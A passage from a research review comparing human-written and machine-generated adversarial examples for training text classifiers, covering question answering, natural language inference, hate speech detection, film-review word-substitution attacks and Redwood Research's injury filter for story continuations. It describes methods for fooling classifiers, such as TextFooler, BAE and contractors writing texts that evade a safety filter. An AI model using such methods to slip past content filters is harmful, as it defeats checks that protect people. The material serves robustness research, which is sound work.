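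The first few human examples seem to help a great deal. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human examples with text from GPT-3.5, on eight datasets for fact checking and question answering. Replacing 90% of the human examples usually hurt performance little, but replacing the last 10% hurt it a lot. In sets of 5,000, having 125 human examples was reliably better than having none. These were mostly ordinary examples rather than adversarial ones, and the estimates of how much synthetic text would make up for 200 human examples vary widely, from a few hundred examples for one dataset to tens of thousands for another. Still, the overall pattern is consistent with the AdversarialQA results, where a modest human set was enough to make a large synthetic one useful.

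### Whether trying to fool a model makes better questions

So far, human-written adversarial data has been the standard that machines are supposed to match. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested that standard in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another model of that generation), or ordinary questions with no model involved. All workers saw the same passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Those in the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so workers who fooled it with all five doubled their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 150,000 questions.

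Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. If two of a passage's five adversarial questions had fooled BERT, for example, one set included those two, a second included two of the five chosen at random, and a third included two of the ordinary questions. Comparing these sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

Training on adversarial questions generally gave better results on AdversarialQA. RoBERTa gave exactly the recorded answer to 21.9% of the questions that had fooled RoBERTa after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets after training on ordinary questions. The main exception was DROP, which tests reasoning with quantities and whose questions also had to fool a model.

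Questions that had fooled the model were usually worse training material than a random selection of the same workers' questions. On SQuAD, BERT's rate of exact answers was 42.6% after training on the successful attacks, 51.9% after training on the random selection, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. One likely reason is label noise. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly counts as fooled, so mislabeled questions are overrepresented among successful attacks, just as they are among questions that pass a strong filter. Checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions.

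Another reason is that workers stopped asking the kinds of questions the model answered correctly. In the BERT comparison, 148 of 1,130 ordinary validation questions began with "when", but only 50 of the successful attacks did. Training on those attacks gives a model few examples of questions about dates, which are common in most real collections of questions.

The contrast with the gains from AdversarialQA depends partly on whether adversarial questions are added to existing data or replace it. Bartolo and colleagues recovered their losses on ordinary questions by adding SQuAD back to the training data. The differences in the randomized study also shrank when Kaushik and colleagues added each set to 23,100 existing questions. But outside adversarial tests, the ordinary questions usually remained at least as good for training, and they cost less to write. The case for paying people to write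 adversarial questions is therefore strongest when the model's users are likely to try to fool it.

This also makes the generator look like a better substitute. It learns the style of adversarial questions, and its filter favors questions on which several models agree, which may remove some of the mistakes that accumulate in successful human attacks. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. A test would require another group in the randomized study, with synthetic questions matched to the same passages.

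### Model-written versions of two reading tests

The 2021 generator needed thousands of human examples. A modern language model can write questions from instructions alone, so the human examples may be unnecessary. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a crowdsourced test of whether a model understands negation. Both are test sets, so the study provides no direct evidence about training, but it measures validity and difficulty separately.

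Each bundle in CondaQA pairs a question with an original passage and three edited versions of it. In one original passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of" a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, which reverses the answer. A model gets the full bundle right only if it answers the question correctly for all four passages.

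The instructions written for crowdworkers worked badly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues split the task into a chain of smaller steps. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to a model discarded those that broke a rule. In samples of a hundred or more, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid. Validity for DROP had been 100% on the 16 examples used to tune the prompt, which shows that such small checks can overestimate quality.

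Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and machine-generated questions without knowing which was which. They judged 65% of the machine's CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. They also preferred the machine's questions slightly more often than the human ones. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the machine's questions being simpler, because a simple question follows the guidelines more obviously than an inventive one. The human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and the machine's averaged 18.

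Models generally scored higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o answered 70% of the human-written questions correctly and 84% of the generated ones, and o3-mini went from 72% to 83%. Llama 3.3's score barely changed on single questions, but on full bundles it fell from 51% to 36%, which moved the model from first to last among five. These figures are based on only 44 generated bundles, so the exact ranking is not very reliable, but a developer choosing between models would still be unwise to treat the two versions as interchangeable.

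The gap on DROP looks larger, with GPT-4o scoring 61.7 F1 on the human version and 84.8 on the generated one, but the human sample included only questions for which earlier researchers had written a harder variant. When Gill and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, it scored 83.1, so the generated questions are hardly easier than those in the full test. The original DROP writers also had to write questions that the BiDAF model got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. CondaQA is better evidence because its full validation set gives about the same scores as the small sample.

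Gill and colleagues describe generation as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing, but they also paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to find out which generated questions had a clear answer. Making the questions harder would mean repeating this check after every change to the prompt, or putting a model in the loop, which brings back the problems of adversarial collection.

### Current models as question writers

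GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models write valid questions more reliably, at least where the answer is easy to check. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), students examined machine-made counterparts of 200 problems from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. They found 198 accurate and judged 187 to be as hard as the originals. However, each counterpart starts from a human problem and inherits its difficulty. Models are less reliable at writing questions about what people mean. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), eight models wrote some 6,400 questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments, and human reviewers removed about a quarter of them (1,660).

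Difficulty is still the weaker point of machine-written questions in several comparisons. *STELLAR-E* (2026) reports that models scored an average of 5.7 points higher on a synthetic test than on Mintaka, the human-made set it was meant to resemble, and that one weak model scored 10.9 points higher in English. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models rate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing exam. GPT-5.4 tended to rate the questions as easier than they had proved for test-takers. A model that can't tell which questions are hard will have trouble writing hard ones on request. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) told models to stump one another with any question they liked. The models mostly asked factual questions, and nearly all were better at answering than at stumping.

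*CHIMERA* (2026), by contrast, reports that two model judges ranked mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard. The judges scored clarity, sound wording and depth of reasoning, but not how often anyone got the problems wrong. Higher rankings may not mean harder problems, since the researchers in the CondaQA comparison preferred questions that turned out to be easier for models.

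In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models design about 16,700 test items and found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between a model's skill at designing items and its skill at answering them. Models that wrote more invalid items also produced tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

Newer generators have a clearer advantage where a program can verify the answer. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs of things. The language model Kimi K2 wrote the questions, and a program ran each one as a database query to confirm that it returned the answer. This check removes most of the label noise, which the six-model vote in the 2021 generator only reduced. After training on these questions and existing ones, the small models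 answered more accurately than much larger models. The training also rewarded the small models for finding the facts that support an answer, so the result doesn't show how much the new questions contributed.

Combining human and synthetic data doesn't always help. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of responses in which a person or a model had marked the better one. Models trained on both human and synthetic pairs generally did worse than models trained on the better source alone. The tasks were helpfulness and summarization, where no query can settle who is right, and nobody was attacking the trained models. None of these newer studies repeats the live test of 2021, in which new crowdworkers tried to fool models trained with and without the machine's questions.

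## Training experiments in inference and hate speech detection

Recruiting new crowdworkers to attack each retrained model, as in the 2021 live test, is slow and expensive. Existing attacks can partly replace new ones if people wrote them in rounds, each against a stronger model than the last. A researcher can train a model on the first round plus machine-written data, then test it on the later rounds as if they were new attacks.

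### Three rounds of human attacks

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected natural language inference data in rounds of this kind. A crowdworker received a short passage and a label, and had to write a sentence (the hypothesis) that fit the label but the model would label differently. One passage describes a rugby crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto the field. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral". Workers saw the model's probabilities after each try and had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

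In the first round, workers attacked a BERT-Large model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second, they attacked RoBERTa, a stronger model also trained on the first round's attacks and a fact-checking dataset. The software picked one of several RoBERTa copies at random for each turn, so workers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, Nie and colleagues added the second round's attacks to the training data and took passages from news, fiction and court transcripts as well as Wikipedia.

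The share of attempts that were confirmed breaks, meaning they fooled the model and passed the check, fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third. The average time per confirmed break rose from 199 seconds to 355, then fell to 284. The three rounds gave about 163,000 training examples, including many unchecked attempts that the model got right, while the test sets contain only confirmed breaks. Confirmed breaks were much better training material than an equal number of unchecked examples. This fits the suspicion that label noise explains why successful attacks did so badly in the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues.

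Training on one round did little to improve accuracy on the next. BERT-Large trained on SNLI, MNLI and the first round scored 44.2% on first-round test items, 32.6% on the second round and 29.3% on the third. Guessing gives about 33%. Adding the second round to the training data brought accuracy on that round to 45.2%, but accuracy on the third was still only 33.4%. Later rounds are a reasonable substitute for future attacks because the workers had similar instructions and the same interface, but worked with new passages and a model already trained on examples from earlier rounds.

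Some of the progress within a round comes from learning the writers' habits. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test sets, so no model trained on those workers' sentences. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on these workers' items. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but RoBERTa without any Adversarial NLI training did no worse on these items than on the rest, so the items don't seem to be harder. Human training data may have had a similar advantage in the AdversarialQA experiments, plausibly also about four points.

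### Imitating the first round

Sinha and colleagues asked how much more protection a developer could get from the first round alone. They trained a BERT-Large classifier on SNLI, MNLI and the first round's 16,946 examples, and generated new attacks with T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They chose T5 partly because it is no better at inference than BERT-Large, so any improvement should come from imitating human attackers and not from using a more capable model.

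Their simpler method, direct imitation, trains T5 to produce the hypothesis that a human attacker wrote for a given passage and label. T5 then writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each passage.

The other method, imitation with controlled exploration, tries to keep the labels right. T5 first learns both to write the human hypotheses and to predict their labels. A very small classifier then learns to predict the label from T5's internal activations. During generation, this classifier steers T5 one word at a time. Before each new word, the program makes ten small adjustments to T5 that reduce a combined error:

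error = label error + λ × copying error

The label error is large when the small classifier gives the intended label a low probability based on the text so far. The copying error is large when the text differs greatly from the human original, and λ sets the weight of this error. After finishing a hypothesis, the program restores T5 to its earlier state.

In practice, this method mostly recombines phrases from human-written attacks. For example, it combined one attack about Nassau County's population rising from 2010 to 2016 with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population rose from 2010 to 2016.

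The table shows accuracy on human attacks in percent. Every classifier had already trained on the ordinary data and the first round.

| Further training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Controlled exploration from round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| Direct imitation of SNLI and MNLI | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
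| Controlled exploration from SNLI and MNLI | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| TextFooler edits of round 1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack edits of round 1 | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Round 2, written by people | 52.7 | 41.6 | 38.4 |

Both imitation methods improved accuracy on the two unseen rounds by 6 to 11 points. These gains are large compared with the variation between training runs, although the 43.4% figure has a standard error of almost three points.

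The last row allows a comparison that Sinha and colleagues don't make. A classifier trained with machine imitations of the first round did about as well as one trained with 45,460 more human examples when both were tested on the third round, which neither had trained on. Nie and colleagues' BERT-Large, trained on both human rounds, did better on the second round (45.2%) and worse on the third (33.4%), so the exact ranking depends on how the training was done. Still, a developer with one round of attacks could apparently get much of the benefit of a second round from machine-generated examples. The second human round was also useful as material for the generator, since accuracy rose to 48.1% on the second round and 42.8% on the third when controlled exploration imitated both human rounds.

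These accuracies are all low, and part of the improvement may not reflect better language understanding. The third-round baseline of 29.4% is below chance because people wrote those items to mislead similar models. A classifier that merely lost the patterns those items exploit and chose labels at random would gain about four points. The three scores near 33% for controlled exploration from ordinary data look much like random guessing.

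Some of the gains may also come from annotation artifacts. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the passages, and it scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third. With the passages it scored only 48.9% and 44.4%. A model can therefore score in the low forties by learning only how attackers phrase their hypotheses, and T5 was copying that phrasing. Testing the improved classifiers without the passages would show how much of their gain came from artifacts.

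The imitations also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. Training on the first round had already lowered MNLI accuracy from 86% to 77%, and controlled exploration lowered it further, to 66%. This loss may be avoidable, since Nie and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary and adversarial data together and its accuracy fell by only about one point or less.

The most important limit of these experiments is that nobody attacked the new classifiers. The second- and third-round workers had been trying to fool RoBERTa, years before these classifiers existed, so they could not look for weaknesses that the synthetic data left or created. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave new attacks to future work. The live test in question answering is stronger evidence on this point, although its generator had more human attacks to learn from.

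### How many human examples the generator needs

To find the smallest number of human-written examples that would help, Sinha and colleagues trained the direct-imitation generator on samples of different sizes from the first round and had it write 10,000 examples each time. Samples of 100 or 200 gave essentially no benefit. With 500, accuracy on the third round rose from 29.4% to 32.6%, but accuracy on the second fell slightly, from 32.5% to 30.8%. With 1,024, accuracy was about 36% on both. A cautious estimate of the minimum is therefore closer to 1,000 examples than to 500.

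Even that figure is too optimistic for a project starting from scratch. Only the generator was limited to a small set of human examples; the classifier had already trained on all 16,946. A project with only 1,000 human attacks would start with a weaker classifier, and this experiment doesn't show how much imitations of those attacks would improve it.

The number of generated examples also affects accuracy. In another experiment, the generator was trained on the whole first round. With 10,000 of its examples, the classifier scored 41.8% on that round, below its starting point of 44.1%. It needed 200,000 to exceed that starting point, and it did best with 850,000, at 48.2%. With 1.6 million, accuracy fell to 43.9%. On the second round, the classifier scored 32.3% with 10,000 examples, lower than with the generator trained on only 1,024 human attacks. Differences of a few points between these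 runs are probably noise.

### Attacks that look good and train badly

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are algorithms that substitute words in human-written attacks, but they don't learn how people attack. Training on their output cut first-round accuracy by 20 and 9 points, respectively. Training on imitations of ordinary inference data also lowered accuracy on that round. The same methods had little effect or helped slightly on the third round, but the first-round losses are clear enough that a developer can't assume extra adversarial data will be harmless.

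The usual quality checks would not have given a reason to avoid TextFooler. Sinha and colleagues rated 100 examples from each of three generators by hand, then measured how often the correctly labelled ones fooled the classifier trained on the first round.

| Generator | Label correct | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% |
| Controlled exploration | 78% | 88% |

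TextFooler had a higher success rate than either imitation method and more accurate labels than direct imitation. Its output was also more similar to the second round of human attacks, according to an automatic measure that compares two collections of text. Direct imitation still produced far better training data, even though most of its labels were wrong. In the previous section's question-answering experiments, by contrast, correcting the answers was decisive.

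One possible explanation is that some wrong labels do more damage than others. A model may average out scattered errors, but it learns a consistent mistake if an algorithm keeps breaking the link between two sentences while leaving the label "follows from". After training on TextFooler's edits, BERT-Large scored 13% on SNLI, far below chance, which suggests that it had learned a wrong pattern and was not just guessing.

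Sinha and colleagues conclude that success rate, label noise and similarity to human attacks don't predict whether data will be useful. Their examples show that a better score on any one of these doesn't always mean better training data, but the broader claim has less support. The correlations come from a handful of generators and none is statistically significant, so a real relationship is still possible. The correlation between success rate and first-round accuracy was −0.98. If that held up with more generators, a low success rate would be an excellent predictor of high first-round accuracy. The generator with the most correct labels also produced the best classifier on two of the three rounds. These measures may still help in comparing versions of one method, but a developer choosing between methods has to train a model on the data and test it on human attacks.

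### The same methods on hate speech

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on a hate speech dataset that people wrote in four rounds, the last three of them adversarial. In the adversarial rounds, people wrote texts that fooled a RoBERTa classifier, then edited each one to make a second text, often with the opposite label. The metric is AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

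The baseline classifier, trained on the first two rounds, scored 0.76 on the second. Direct imitation of that round raised the score to 0.84, and controlled exploration raised it to 0.83. On the two unseen rounds, only controlled exploration improved the scores, from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but the standard errors are about 0.02, as large as the gains. The hate speech experiment therefore supports using imitation against attacks like those already seen, but provides little evidence about later ones.

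Word substitution did better in hate speech detection than in inference, which makes sense because people had made half of the hate speech dataset by small edits. It raised the second-round score to 0.78 but gave no benefit on the later rounds.

### Machines write and people label

The main weakness of both imitation methods is wrong labels, which people can correct. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write inference examples and paid crowdworkers to label them and, if necessary, revise them. The researchers looked for examples on which a model was uncertain but didn't require a model to get them wrong, so the examples aren't strictly adversarial.

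WANLI used a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI to select the quarter of MNLI examples on which the model's confidence in the right answer varied most during training. Each was grouped with four others that had the same label and similar representations in the model. These groups tended to share a kind of reasoning. One example concerned a 5% chance that a part is free of defects and a 95% chance that it has one. Prompted with that example's group, GPT-3 wrote that 1% of the seats were vacant, so 99% were occupied.

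A filter then kept the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most during training. Liu and colleagues had saved the model after each of its five passes through the training data. For each new example, they computed the standard deviation of each label's probability across the five saved copies and took the largest. If the copies give "follows from" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.23. If the probabilities stay between 0.90 and 0.94, it is about 0.01, and the filter would probably discard the example.

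Liu and colleagues had two workers review each of 118,724 examples and kept 107,885. Only 3.5% of these contain human revisions. In trials, workers who revised freely had often reintroduced familiar artifacts, so Liu and colleagues accepted a revision only when both workers had revised the example.

The human labels were more important than the revisions. GPT-3 received equal numbers of examples of all three labels, but workers judged just 15% of its output to be contradictions. A fully automatic version would have mislabelled many of the other examples. GPT-3 cost $678 and the labels cost about $28,500 at 12 cents each, so the total was roughly 27 cents per finished example.

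Liu and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa-large on different datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. HANS is the test with sentence pairs like "The judge near the lawyer slept". The diagnostic set contains sentence pairs that experts chose to cover many features of language.

| Training data | Examples | Adversarial NLI | HANS | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 32.4 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
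| WANLI | 103,000 | 41.1 | 89.3 | 72.7 |
| Adversarial NLI | 163,000 | 55.2 | 80.6 | 65.7 |
| Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 56.6 | 88.6 | 72.8 |

Models trained on WANLI did better than models trained on MNLI on all eight out-of-domain tests, with about a quarter of the examples. They also did better than models trained on equally large subsets of MNLI, including its most ambiguous examples and a set filtered with AFLite. GPT-3's new sentences therefore helped in a way that selecting existing examples did not. On MNLI's own test items, however, models trained only on WANLI scored about ten points lower than those trained on MNLI.

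On test examples written by human attackers, models trained on human-written attacks scored 14 points higher than models trained on WANLI. Some of that advantage comes from testing on data from the same project, but even if familiarity with the writers added four or five points, it wouldn't explain the whole gap. Training on WANLI gave better results on the other two tests in the table, and combining the datasets kept nearly all of both advantages. The case for machine-written examples depends heavily on whether the developer expects hostile users or just unfamiliar text. Neither dataset is purely human or purely machine-made, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to rebuild WANLI with individual steps left out, so the value of the human labels in training hasn't been measured.

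### Twenty rounds instead of three

The human data in these comparisons comes from a few rounds of writing. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether people's attacks become more valuable over more rounds. To keep this affordable, they used ten passages and asked only whether a hypothesis follows from the passage.

One group of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses without a model. A second group tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that trained on the group's new examples after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds, and other workers checked the labels. The test set contained about 1,000 hypotheses that researchers had written on the same passages without trying to fool any model.

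For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy. Their benefit then levelled off, while attacks on the updated model kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on those attacks scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. Training on attacks against the unchanging model gave a result between the two. People scored 93.2%.

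This may explain some of the disappointing results for adversarial data in Kaushik and colleagues' single-round study. Workers facing an improving model had to keep changing their approach, and their sentences became more complex over the rounds. The final set had more varied wording and fewer artifacts than the ordinary one. A model given only the hypotheses correctly predicted 69.7% of the final set's labels, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary set.

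Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that a small number of them was still better value, which is plausible once ordinary examples have stopped helping. But the advantage didn't extend beyond the ten passages, since the three final models did about equally well on HANS and MNLI. With some 700 examples per passage, the models may have learned a lot about those passages but little about inference in general.

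No group in this experiment used machine-written attacks. A generator that imitates one early round might stop helping, as the ordinary examples did, or it might benefit from each new round of human attacks.

### Newer generators and human seeds

More recent generators still do better when they start from human material, but that material no longer has to be a large set of attacks. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 4 write inference examples. They kept the examples that a small RoBERTa model got wrong but three other language models all labelled as intended. Another program learned which kinds of failure were worth training on.

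This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 75.0% to 76.3% when the prompt contained no examples, but accuracy on SNLI fell slightly below its initial 88.5%. When the prompt included six related examples from an existing labelled dataset, one version reached 80.3% on Adversarial NLI and 92.1% on SNLI. On MNLI, however, most of the gain came without any examples. The starting score of 75% on Adversarial NLI is hard to reconcile with the 31% that Nie and colleagues report for a larger RoBERTa without adversarial training, so only comparisons within the study are safe. The study also has no group trained on new human attacks.

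Gains on machine-written tests can shrink when the test is new. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to make six kinds of small edits to inference examples. Training a model on such edited examples cut its average error across the six kinds from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original test set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one.

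In *PersonaHate*, a paper on hate speech, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight mostly small language models write in the voices of imagined speakers. More than half of the speaker descriptions came from real posts on an extremist message board, and the rest from a general collection. Six automatic judges labelled the results, and a majority of human raters agreed with 87% of their labels. With one of the models, speakers based on real posts produced hateful text 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the others, but the others' wording was more varied. People contributed to this data too, through posts they had written for another purpose.

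Zhang and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa detector trained on the four-round human dataset from Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Its average F1 on four outside tests was 75.2. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the detector flags.) Further training on 67,000 synthetic texts raised the average to 78.1. DeBERTa-v3, a newer model trained only on the synthetic texts, scored 77.5. That is a good result for data that took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor to generate, excluding the cost of the judges. But the two detectors differ in model as well as training data, one of the four tests is machine-written, and none consists of attacks on a detector.

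Other comparisons in toxicity detection disagree, possibly because the synthetic text differs in variety. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite abusive sentences politely. Models trained on machine-written abuse did up to 30% worse than those trained on human-written abuse, because the generators kept reusing a small set of insults. *ToxiGAN* (2026), however, reports that synthetic toxic text can be as effective as real annotated text when little real text is available.

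The amount of data may explain why these results differ. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares human and synthetic training examples for text classification in several languages. Up to about 100 examples, the two were equally useful. Beyond that, human examples kept improving the classifier while the gains from synthetic ones began to level off, and at 400 the gap was as much as 5% in widely used languages and 10% in others. Such a gap could arise because human training and test data share artifacts, but human examples kept their advantage when Ashok and May checked for this in their own experiments by testing on other datasets.

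## People and algorithms attacking the same text classifier

In the inference experiments, training on TextFooler's word substitutions gave little protection against human attackers, but this result doesn't show whether people are better than algorithms at substituting words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared the two directly. People and four algorithms attacked the same classifier using the same 170 film reviews. Both could replace single words but not add, delete or move any.

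### The film review experiment

The classifier was a RoBERTa model that sorted reviews from the film site IMDb into positive and negative with 93.8% accuracy. The human attackers were 43 crowdworkers, paid $12.40 each. After three practice tasks, each received four reviews and had to edit them to flip the classifier's prediction while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. They saw the new prediction after every change, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. They had to submit at least 15 changes to a review before moving on to the next.

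TextFooler ranks the words of a review by their influence on the classifier, then replaces them one at a time with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. It uses a separate model to compare sentences and find the replacements that best preserve the meaning. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to predict others that could fill the gap, so its replacements fit the context but may not keep the original meaning.

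Genetic keeps a pool of altered copies of the review and makes new ones from those that come closest to fooling the classifier. SememePSO replaces words with others that share their sememes, or smallest units of meaning. It keeps a swarm of candidate reviews and moves each one towards the best versions found so far.

Other crowdworkers then rated the results from 1 to 5, some for sentiment and some for naturalness. A review counted as keeping its sentiment if its average sentiment rating fell on the same side of 3 as its original label. In the table, "valid" means a review fooled the classifier and kept its sentiment. The naturalness and query figures cover only valid reviews, while the grammar column gives the share of all altered reviews that had more grammatical errors than the original.

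| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the sentiment | Valid, of all reviews | Loss of naturalness (points) | More grammar errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

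People fooled the classifier on 83 of the 170 reviews, and about 48 of those kept their sentiment, so 28% of the human attacks were valid successes. TextFooler fooled it on 169 reviews, about 157 of them validly, which is 92%. (These estimates assume that the 80 texts Mozes and colleagues dropped for having an average rating of exactly 3 would have kept their sentiment as often as the rest.) Genetic and BAE fooled the classifier less often than people did but had 8 to 12 more valid successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

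No algorithm's successful attacks differed significantly from people's in naturalness, but with only about 48 valid human examples, the test could have missed a large difference. BAE's grammar was by far the worst. For example, it replaced "dullest" with "liest", which isn't a word, in a review that called a film one of the dullest the reviewer had seen.

The other replacements for "dullest" show how lenient the sentiment test is. A crowdworker chose "simplest", TextFooler "neatest" and SememePSO "deepest". None of these means "dullest", yet the raters still judged every version of the review clearly negative, presumably because the rest of the text made the opinion clear. A long review expresses its opinion many times, while a single word can change the correct answer in natural language inference, which may be why so many of TextFooler's inference examples had wrong labels. *How do humans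 perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later study of word-based attacks, also found that such changes can alter what readers understand, and criticised earlier research for neglecting human judgement.

### Why people did worse

People changed the sentiment of reviews more often than the programs did, which is a little surprising since only the people understand the reviews. The feedback workers received is probably one reason. The easiest way to move a sentiment classifier's score is to change the sentiment, and a worker watching the score fall may gradually do this without noticing. TextFooler, by contrast, checks meaning as part of its search.

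The scoring may have made this worse. Mozes and colleagues rated the first version of each review that fooled the classifier, so a worker who fooled it on the sixth change and repaired the meaning on the ninth got no credit for the repair. Researchers in language technology fooled the classifier even less often than the crowdworkers did. Perhaps they took the instruction to preserve the meaning more seriously, but there are no ratings of their reviews.

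The algorithms also had far more tries. TextFooler made nearly 50 times as many queries per valid success as people did. Mozes and colleagues present people's low query count as a sign of efficiency and suggest that algorithms could learn from how people choose words. They also suggest giving the algorithms the same limit on tries as people, which would make the success rates easier to compare.

The figure of 10.9 queries excludes those used to colour the words. To measure a word's influence, the software replaces it with a meaningless token and queries the classifier again, so a 200-word review needs about 200 extra queries. With these included, people would need roughly as many queries as BAE. People also took 111 minutes on average to finish their four reviews, while a small classifier can answer a few hundred queries in seconds. The human advantage therefore matters mainly if the target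 limits queries or charges for them.

*LBA* (2026) describes a word-substitution attack designed for very small query budgets, against a classifier that returns only a label, not probabilities. On a set of film reviews, GPT-4o scored its examples higher for preserved meaning and fluency than those of four rival algorithms, but the fluency score was still only 38%. The study included no human attackers, so the comparison that Mozes and colleagues proposed is still missing.

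### What the rule took from the writers

The practice tasks give some idea of how much the restrictions lowered people's success rate. People fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write a review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they had to swap words in an existing review but could ignore its meaning and grammar. The rate fell to 49% only when they had to swap single words and also preserve the meaning.

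Someone who writes freely can first decide what to say and then look for wording that the classifier will misread. For example, a reviewer might describe at length what everyone else admired about a film and then disagree in half a sentence. The word rule makes this impossible. The writer can only try near-synonyms until one works, and a program has an advantage at that task.

The study therefore can't show whether people or programs write better attacks when they can write anything. The 80% isn't comparable with TextFooler's 99.4%, because no algorithm had to write a review from scratch. Mozes and colleagues also don't report how many of the freely written reviews had the sentiment their writers intended. Most of the human-written breaks in the earlier sections, such as the question about the length of the Rhine, came from free writing.

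The rule also suits an older kind of attack algorithm. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write attacks that keep a text's meaning, and it targets language models that classify text without special training. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) points out that attacking classifiers used to require advanced machine learning, whereas now almost anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a statement. If someone repeated the film review experiment today without the rule, both people and algorithms would have more freedom in how they changed the text.

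### A filter for injuries in stories

A year after the film review study, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, let people write freely and then gave them a program to help. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for situations in which a single failure could be a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury or made an existing one worse.

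The team first trained the classifier, a DeBERTa model, on 166,210 labelled pieces of story. Contractors then attacked it by writing their own prompts and continuations. They could submit a text if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05, meaning it detected almost no sign of one. Next, the team instructed GPT-3 to paraphrase these texts, changing the names and details but keeping the key events. For each original, the team kept up to ten paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.

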